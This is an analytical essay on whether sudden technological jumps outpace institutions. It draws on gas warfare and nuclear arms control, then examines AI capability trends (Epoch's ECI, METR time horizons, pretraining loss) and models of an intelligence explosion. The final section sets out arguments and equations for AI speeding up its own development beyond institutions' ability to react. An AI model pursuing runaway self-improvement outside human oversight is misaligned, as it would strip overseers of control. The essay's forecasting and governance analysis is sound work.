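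Joy reports that British and French commanders ignored about two weeks of intelligence warnings of a gas attack. *Gases in Modern Warfare*, a 1918 medical editorial, recalled that such an attack had seemed so unlikely that the first reports "were scarcely credited". On 22 April the gas opened a gap more than four miles wide in the Allied line near Ypres, in Belgium. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) gives more than 1,000 dead and about 4,000 wounded, while Joy gives perhaps 800 dead and up to 3,000 incapacitated.

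The Germans released gas again two days later and four more times in May. Heller writes that Allied troops now had primitive masks, and the Germans advanced no more than a few hundred yards beyond the limit of their first attack. The masks were little more than cloth pads soaked in chemicals, and Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* includes a report from that June that they failed against dense gas. By July the British had a chemically treated hood covering the whole head, and in 1916 they introduced a respirator with a replaceable filter. According to the National Library of Medicine (2017), better masks had brought chemical warfare to a stalemate by the spring of 1917.

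The stalemate ended when the Germans first used mustard gas in July 1917. It burned the skin as well as the lungs, so soldiers needed protective clothing too. Civilians near the front often had no masks. Fitzgerald estimates that gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths during the war, so even very fast protection did not prevent a great deal of harm.

On 17 June 1925, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It came into force on 8 February 1928, almost thirteen years after Ypres. It did not stop countries from making or storing the weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notes that many members reserved the right to use them in retaliation or against countries outside the treaty. A ban on possession came into force only in April 1997. The last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023, according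 to PreventionWeb's *A century of chemical weapons*.

An army could issue gas masks without anyone's permission and replace them when a better design was ready. But a ban needed the agreement of the countries most likely to use gas, and the wording of the 1899 Hague declaration could not be changed in the middle of a war. There was no equivalent of a mask against nuclear weapons. Radar could detect incoming missiles but could not protect the cities they were aimed at, so most of the protection had to come from deterrence or agreements between rivals.

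### Whether institutions were too slow or unwilling

In these cases, governments may have been unwilling to react rather than too slow. If they did not want to give up a weapon, a longer warning might not have changed their response.

The Baruch Plan strongly supports this objection. The UN set up a commission, which debated the plan and voted on it within seventeen months of Hiroshima, two years and eight months before the first Soviet test. Diplomats had enough time to reach an agreement, but their governments disagreed about what it should contain. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, and many American officials wanted to keep the bomb. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a grave security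 risk to the Soviet Union.

Unwillingness also accounts for much of the delay in banning gas. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), Britain raised the subject in July 1920 with a League of Nations advisory commission made up entirely of military officers. They answered that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other common methods of warfare if armies used it only against combatants, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. In 1922 five powers agreed to a treaty banning chemical warfare, but it never came into force because France objected to its provisions on submarines and refused to ratify it.

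Governments drafted the Geneva Protocol quickly by comparison. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *1925 Geneva Protocol* dates the conference from 4 May to 17 June 1925, so the talks took about six weeks from opening to signing. Some countries took much longer to ratify the protocol. The United States signed it in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

Limiting the number of missiles required both countries to be willing and each to have a way of counting the other's missiles. In January 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing missiles that travelled through outer space, but they did not agree. The 1972 agreements relied largely on satellites to count missiles, and the United States did not recover its first successful satellite photographs of Soviet territory until August 1960. Before then, a treaty would have needed the kind of on-the-ground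 inspections that the Soviet Union had refused in 1946.

Still, slowness and unwillingness are hard to separate completely, because a jump can make governments less willing to agree. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. A freeze would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind, while the United States would have lost its advantage by disarming early. Zaidi and Dafoe think this imbalance made it hard to design a transition that was safe for both. The two countries agreed to limit missiles only after each had built more than a thousand. If they had developed nuclear weapons gradually and at the same pace, a deal might have been easier, though their other quarrels would have remained.

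A bad forecast also made American officials less willing to compromise. Many expected to keep their atomic monopoly for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and modern industry. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. If officials had believed Bush and Conant's estimate that the monopoly would last four years, they would have had a stronger reason to bargain, but that would not have changed Stalin's mind.

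The objection is therefore largely right about agreements between rivals. The 15 years for missiles and the 25 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly reflect how long governments took to want a treaty, and in some cases to find a way of checking compliance, rather than how long officials needed to write one. Extra warning would have been more useful to the Allied commanders at Ypres, who could have issued crude masks without Germany's agreement. But they already had two weeks' notice and did not believe it.

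### Overruns without a jump

The ten events also don't show how often institutions fell behind without a jump, because AI Impacts was looking only for jumps. If institutions had fallen behind a hundred technologies, and only three of those cases had started with a jump, the table would look the same. It can suggest how often institutions fell behind after a large jump, but not how often a jump was the cause when they fell behind.

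In most cases where institutions fell behind, the technology probably spread smoothly, as computer hacking, high-frequency trading, CFCs and early American aviation did. These examples are hand-picked, so they cannot show what proportion of cases fit this pattern, but they were easy to find, whereas AI Impacts needed a long search to find ten large jumps.

*Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* leaves nuclear weapons out of its estimates because it is unclear what a regulatory lag would mean for them. Governments controlled the bomb from the beginning, and no international body has ever had meaningful control over it. Hacking and trading are closer to the usual case, in which private people adopt a technology and the state reacts later. All three jumps that came too fast for institutions were weapons that a government had ordered, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a government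 would restrain a private company.

The smooth overruns were usually less severe. Early air accidents killed the people involved, and the flash crash cost traders money, but lawmakers could still prevent later accidents and losses. CFCs came closer to causing damage that nobody could repair in a lifetime. Nuclear weapons killed tens of thousands of people on the first day they were used. If this pattern holds more widely, jumps cause a small share of overruns but a larger share of the worst ones, though two or three weapons are very weak evidence.

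Even the nuclear case was only partly a jump. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959, so it doubled at least every 16 months on average. The jump in 1945 made it possible to destroy a city with one bomb, but the danger that a single war could destroy hundreds of cities came from the build-up over the following years, while governments still had no agreement to limit it.

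## Whether measured AI progress has jumped

Many large jumps in older technologies appeared on a single obvious measure, such as the power of a bomb or the height of a tower. AI has no such measure, so researchers track it with broad indices, tests of particular skills and a statistic from the training process. Whether AI has jumped depends on which of these they use.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 researchers at Google and several other institutions claimed that some abilities appear suddenly as language models get larger. They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large ones had it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

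A group at Stanford University replied in 2023 that harsh scoring makes steady progress look like a jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the test gives credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. If p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the group gave partial credit, many of the sudden gains became smooth.

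All-or-nothing scores still matter. A five-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so the danger from it follows the all-or-nothing score. But someone who tracks partial credit can see the danger coming while that score is still near zero.

Later work found that even abilities that improve smoothly are hard to forecast. Researchers can predict pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, fairly well from the model's size, data and computing power. Scores on particular tests are less predictable, in the case of multiple-choice tests partly because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, as quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in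 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

The argument about emergence concerned the size of models, not the date. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether progress over time had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into a single scale of ability;
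- the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces this measure, and Epoch AI used its logarithm;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

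To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI used a standard model from educational testing. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Fitting all the answers at once puts easy and hard tests on one scale, which Epoch AI stretched so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

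Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line with a possible bend. A third used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The other five allowed for acceleration: a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date.

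A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, as the hyperbola did for ship size. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to data up to a cut-off, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured the error in its forecasts for the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether dropping a few points would change which curve forecast best.

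On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and ordinary models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

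WeirdML may differ from the other three measures because developers hadn't concentrated their recent training on such restricted tasks. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The other measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

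The winning curve would also have given little warning. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models until a few existed, so an official who extended the ECI's trend in early 2024 would have expected much slower progress than occurred. "Reasoning" is also a loose label. In the same few months, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering, and the test can't separate these causes.

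### Recent scores and doubling times

Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, when the best score began growing 90% faster. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI when it came out in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174, and then found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point increase equals about four months of progress. The 20-point gain in the year between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 was somewhat faster than that trend.

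If one model jumped far ahead, it would probably keep the lead for a long time. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, lasted a little over three months. Short leads don't rule out jumps, since rivals may make the same jump soon afterwards.

Time horizons have grown faster than METR first estimated. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion of a later update, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter by akimakimov, reports that METR's February 2026 estimate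 of the doubling time for all models since 2023 was 122.6 days, with a plausible range of about 100 to 149.

How far ahead of schedule AI is depends on where the earlier trend line is drawn. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares several 2025 models with METR's seven-month doubling trend and finds that they arrived only one to three months early. One of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of more than two hours, compared with 36 seconds for the original ChatGPT model.

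Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that growth was exponential. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the steepest part had already passed, which would mean that further gains should shrink. In November, however, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is a serious problem for detecting a jump, because a set of tasks can't show how far a model has gone beyond the longest of them.

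An index can also hide a jump. The ECI's units come from a statistical model, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 160 to 170. Test writers respond to the latest models by making harder tests, which may make the trend look straighter. The time horizon and the ECI could also share a measurement error, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence than it seems.

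### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes from a much simpler calculation. A base model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in a text and compute

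loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Log-perplexity is another name for the same number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly so that developers could agree on safety standards based on it. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times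 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss in this record, although they came out almost three years apart. As thezvi points out, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from what it did after pretraining. The loss then dropped to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

The chart may be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it didn't correct for this, the older losses aren't comparable with the newer ones. That could distort the slope before 2026 but would not produce the later drop. Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. The sample also contains only code. If OpenAI put more code into the training data for its newer models, their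 loss on code would fall faster than their loss on text in general.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its change in pace can be compared with OpenAI's, though the losses themselves cannot. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss was 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive models in 2024 and early 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The outlet describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The drop looks steep partly because it follows a flat stretch; these figures imply that the loss had already fallen by an average of about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026.

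Three unreleased Anthropic models make the curve steeper. The newest, from November, has a loss of 0.225. If it is included, loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier pace. The released models alone imply a smaller speedup. But most of the chart consists of released models, which companies finish some time before the public sees them, so adding unreleased models only at the end makes recent progress look faster than it was.

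### Why loss and ability can move separately

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how large those gains can be. 机器之心 reports the ability scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
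| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's three models with a loss of 0.279.

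In 2024, ability sped up while OpenAI's loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss sped up, but the ability indices did not speed up to match. On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while the ECI and a second index, the MCI, do not.

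Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, but a model taking a hard test may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model with a worse loss could catch up with a better one if it made better use of those tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, a real jump in the models might not show up in an index of test scores, at least until developers train the new models to use those tokens as well as their predecessors did.

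### Three explanations for the acceleration

Some people think AI progress sped up because AI systems now help with AI research. METR examined Anthropic's models on the company's internal index and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR firmly rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That leaves better methods as a likely cause, and AI may have helped to find them. But of the eleven researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and an Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation that METR redacted, saying only that it was not AI.

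dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted about as well. The slope was 1.69 times the earlier one if the acceleration began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to put the model to use. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also considers noise a possible explanation.

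In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's loss has a more ordinary explanation, which is that two years of delayed human work arrived at once. OpenAI reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, its president Greg Brockman described a new model as the result of two years of research. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the ideas it had accumulated and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. Five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with outside estimates that a very large training run takes three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be shown to be better.

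The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), instead uses the ECI and looks at each company separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company's trend is roughly straight before and after its break, so the two doublings don't combine into a fourfold speed-up across the industry. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Coding agents probably contributed little to OpenAI's speed-up, since they were still weak in 2024.

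Both explanations could be true, because gw is discussing pretraining at OpenAI and nostalgebraist is discussing finished models. But the two companies' loss curves fit gw's explanation better. Anthropic also had excellent coding agents in 2026, so if AI assistance were the main reason for OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic's loss should also have started falling much faster. It fell at most about twice as fast as before. A backlog of delayed human research would run out, so that explanation will become much less convincing if OpenAI's loss keeps falling this fast through 2027.

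### Sudden results on single tests

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, came out in March 2026. People could solve every environment in it, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, which is still a gain of more than 69 points in eight months.

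FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, took a little longer. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. Over the same fourteen months, the ECI rose at roughly its usual rate.

Under Epoch AI's formula, scores on a single test can jump while the ECI rises smoothly. A test whose questions all have about the same difficulty covers only a short stretch of the ability scale. Models well below that stretch fail nearly every question and models well above it pass nearly every one, so steady progress can take scores from very low to very high in a short time. The ECI avoids this by combining easy and hard tests. Even when the index rises smoothly, then, a particular ability that worries an institution may still appear within months.

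Research mathematics changed just as quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the previous 26 years.

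### Whether discoveries have accelerated

Famous proofs are a poor measure of the overall pace because nobody keeps a list of the famous problems AI failed to solve. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked instead for changes of slope in public records of discoveries, using January 2026 as a likely turning point. AI agents collected the data for this METR study, and the researchers expect some mistakes remain.

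Reports of software flaws had risen sharply by August 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was on course to disclose about 2.5 times as many flaws as in 2025. The number of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting grew much less. One database recorded a 10% rise in these exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly reported flaws rose 45%. Exploitation may catch up later, because attackers often start to exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

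In mathematics, the study found that progress had probably accelerated, but this was harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. This may not mean more discoveries, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper. Cunningham and Rush also checked several long-standing lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026, which they considered weak evidence.

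The researchers found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic improvement. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by around 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. This puzzled the researchers, because AI companies had announced many algorithmic improvements of their own. One possible reason is that the companies keep their best methods secret. Another is that people had spent far more money on using AI to search for software flaws than on using it to improve these algorithms.

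Parts of the study went out of date within three months. In August it listed six of the seven million-dollar problems as open and found no acceleration in matrix multiplication, one of the seven algorithm records. That record is an exponent that measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. It fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, then only to 2.3713 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower one, as Andreas Maier reported that month.

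### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts measured its historical jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and the same can be done for AI. If progress becomes k times as fast, then after t years it is

(k − 1) × t

years ahead of the old trend. OpenAI's loss, for example, fell 7.1 times as fast for the nine months after February 2026, which put it about 4.6 years ahead. The table applies the formula to the three trends in AI ability and AI Impacts' own method to matrix multiplication.

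| Measure | Change | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 1.9 times as fast from April 2024 | About 2.3 by November 2026 |
| Time horizon | 1.4 to 2 times as fast from 2024 | About 0.5 to 2 by February 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 4 to 10 times as fast from February 2026 | About 2 to 7 by November 2026 |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | 2.3713 to 2.25 in October 2026 | About 990, or 13 |

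The trends in AI's own abilities have sped up, with a modest one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. None has moved ten years ahead of its earlier path, which is the smallest jump that AI Impacts records, and the gains over those earlier paths built up over months or years instead of arriving with one model.

Matrix multiplication is the exception. The new exponent came nearly a thousand years early at the rate from 1990 to 2024, the period since the pace last clearly changed, and 13 years early at the average rate since 1969. By the first estimate, this jump belongs with those made by the transatlantic cables and the Pyramid of Djoser. But no institution needed to respond, because the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without limit, and a better one doesn't necessarily make any real computer faster.

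The unit misleads in the opposite direction for AI's abilities, because AI progresses so much in a year. Before 1945 the best explosives improved by about 0.14% in a typical year, whereas time horizons more than tripled every year even at METR's original, slower rate. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks and a model appeared tomorrow that could complete tasks of 30 working years, the jump would equal a little over nine years of progress at the seven-month doubling time, which is too small for AI Impacts to count.

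Calendar time is more useful to an institution. If a danger begins when AI can complete tasks 16 times as long as it can now, the old doubling time of seven months leaves 28 months to prepare, and the new one of three and a half months leaves 14. The time available halves even though AI Impacts would record no jump. GAO found that 16 US agency rules took just over four years to write on average, and an agency that took that long would be late at either pace.

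## Whether AI could abruptly speed up its own development

When a doubling time halves once, institutions have less time to react but can still plan around the new trend. If AI systems did the research that improves AI, the doubling time might keep shrinking. Researchers have argued for decades about how quickly this could happen, partly because they mean different things by "fast".

### The case for an abrupt takeoff

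The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

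Yudkowsky added a threshold borrowed from nuclear chain reactions. Progress dies out if each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, and runs away if it leads to more than one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky supposed that AI past this threshold would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

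In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, every gain in ability also adds effort, so progress accelerates unless the system becomes harder to improve just as quickly. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

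Human evolution is another argument that AI progress could be abrupt. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same structure, yet only humans have developed science and cities. If a modest change in design made that much difference in brains, it might do the same in AI.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to these arguments in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build AI that is only fairly good at it. Companies will use the weaker system because it is still valuable, so it will already have changed the economy and sped up research by the time the excellent one arrives. The excellent system will then be a modest step beyond its predecessors. This is partly the competition argument for smooth progress, applied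 to AI.

Christiano also doubted that evolution is a good guide to AI progress. Natural selection did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so easy improvements may have gone unused until they happened to help human ancestors survive. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to leave such a large improvement unused.

| Writer | What is timed | What counts as fast |
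|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | From human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes, hours or days |
| Yudkowsky | From the runaway threshold to superintelligence | Weeks or less |
| Christiano | Doublings of the world economy | Output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four |

Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be extremely fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy today. Christiano expected AI to have large effects sooner than believers in an abrupt takeoff did, because weaker systems also matter in a gradual takeoff.

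Both sides could also be right under their own definitions. Mediocre AI could double the world economy over four years, and then one laboratory's systems could go from human-level research to far beyond it in three months. Christiano would call that gradual, but someone measuring the laboratory's progress would call it abrupt.

### A model of the feedback loop

The usual model of this process adapts a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. Let R be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

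g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of A and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers working at once get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If research effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises, so companies have to keep adding researchers and chips to maintain the pace.

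This changes once AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. If λ/β is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the work. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, since a machine could design better machines and still make slower and slower progress.

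For example, suppose the first doubling of A takes six months.

| λ | β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 months | About 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 21 months | About 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A small change in the exponents can make them take ten years instead of three. In the fastest case, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and even an unlimited number would take 46 months in total.

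These cases would be hard to tell apart early on. In the fastest case, the second doubling takes 5.2 months instead of six. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons has an error range of several weeks, so an observer could easily mistake that difference for noise. The acceleration would be obvious after five doublings, but those would take 23 months, and the next five would take less than a year.

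Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this model describes a growing number of AI workers but leaves out the possibility that they also become smarter. The model may therefore understate how fast progress could be. But it also treats improvement as continuous, when in practice a better system has to exist before it can help build the next one.

### What could slow the loop

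Forethought uses the term "generation time" for how long it takes to go around the loop once. It can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the instructions it works under, months when a company trains a new base model, and decades when engineers have to replace a chipmaking technology. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date, as in the fastest case above, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Training a large model takes months, so this seems very unlikely.

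Suppose each doubling in the fastest case needs a new model, and no company can build one in less than three months. The first ten doublings would then take 38 months instead of 35, and the next ten would take 30 months instead of under nine. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the most extreme forms of takeoff but slows the first thousandfold gain only slightly.

A shortage of computing power could limit a speed-up sooner. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and a thousand extra researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for the same chips. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

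Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether research labour can replace the computing power used for experiments. One version of their analysis suggested that it could do so fairly easily, which would allow AI development to speed up abruptly on a fixed stock of chips. A second version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, suggested that the companies needed more of both together, which would make such a speed-up much harder.

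Some new methods may also need larger training runs before they become useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites research which found that software improvements cut the computing power needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. AI researchers limited to today's chips might therefore make discoveries they could not fully use.

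Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up its own development. If AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, research becomes only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the software it is good at and then progress stalls because of the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed.

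The same arithmetic is also one of the better arguments for an abrupt takeoff. Going from 90% automation to 99% raises the limit on the speedup from ten times to a hundred, and automating the last 1% removes it. A long period of modest gains could therefore end suddenly when AI learns to do the last few tasks. That depends on whether AI learns them nearly all at once or one at a time over several years, as Christiano's argument suggests. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one. Repeating those ratings would help show which is happening.

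Finally, many technologies need tests in the physical world. Luuk simulated agents searching for useful discoveries among many false leads. More intelligent agents chose better tests, but their tests took just as long to run. When each test took one unit of time, an agent that always chose the best available test finished in 9.4 units. When each test took 100 units, it needed 902. An agent that usually knew what to test was never more than nine times as fast as one that usually guessed.

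These results follow largely from Luuk's assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test or find a way around it. The assumption is reasonable for a drug trial but less so for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. Luuk accepts that this constraint is weak in purely digital fields. A takeoff could therefore happen in AI software years before it reached medicine and manufacturing.

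### Estimates of the key ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software and research effort have each been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

The ratio is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Two estimates they cite are 2.5-fold and tenfold growth a year. If research effort tripled each year, the first implies a ratio of 0.8 and the second 2.1. The estimates differ partly because the lower one covers only pretraining and the higher one covers the whole process of building a model. In a 2025 study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden likewise used a range for the ratio, from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

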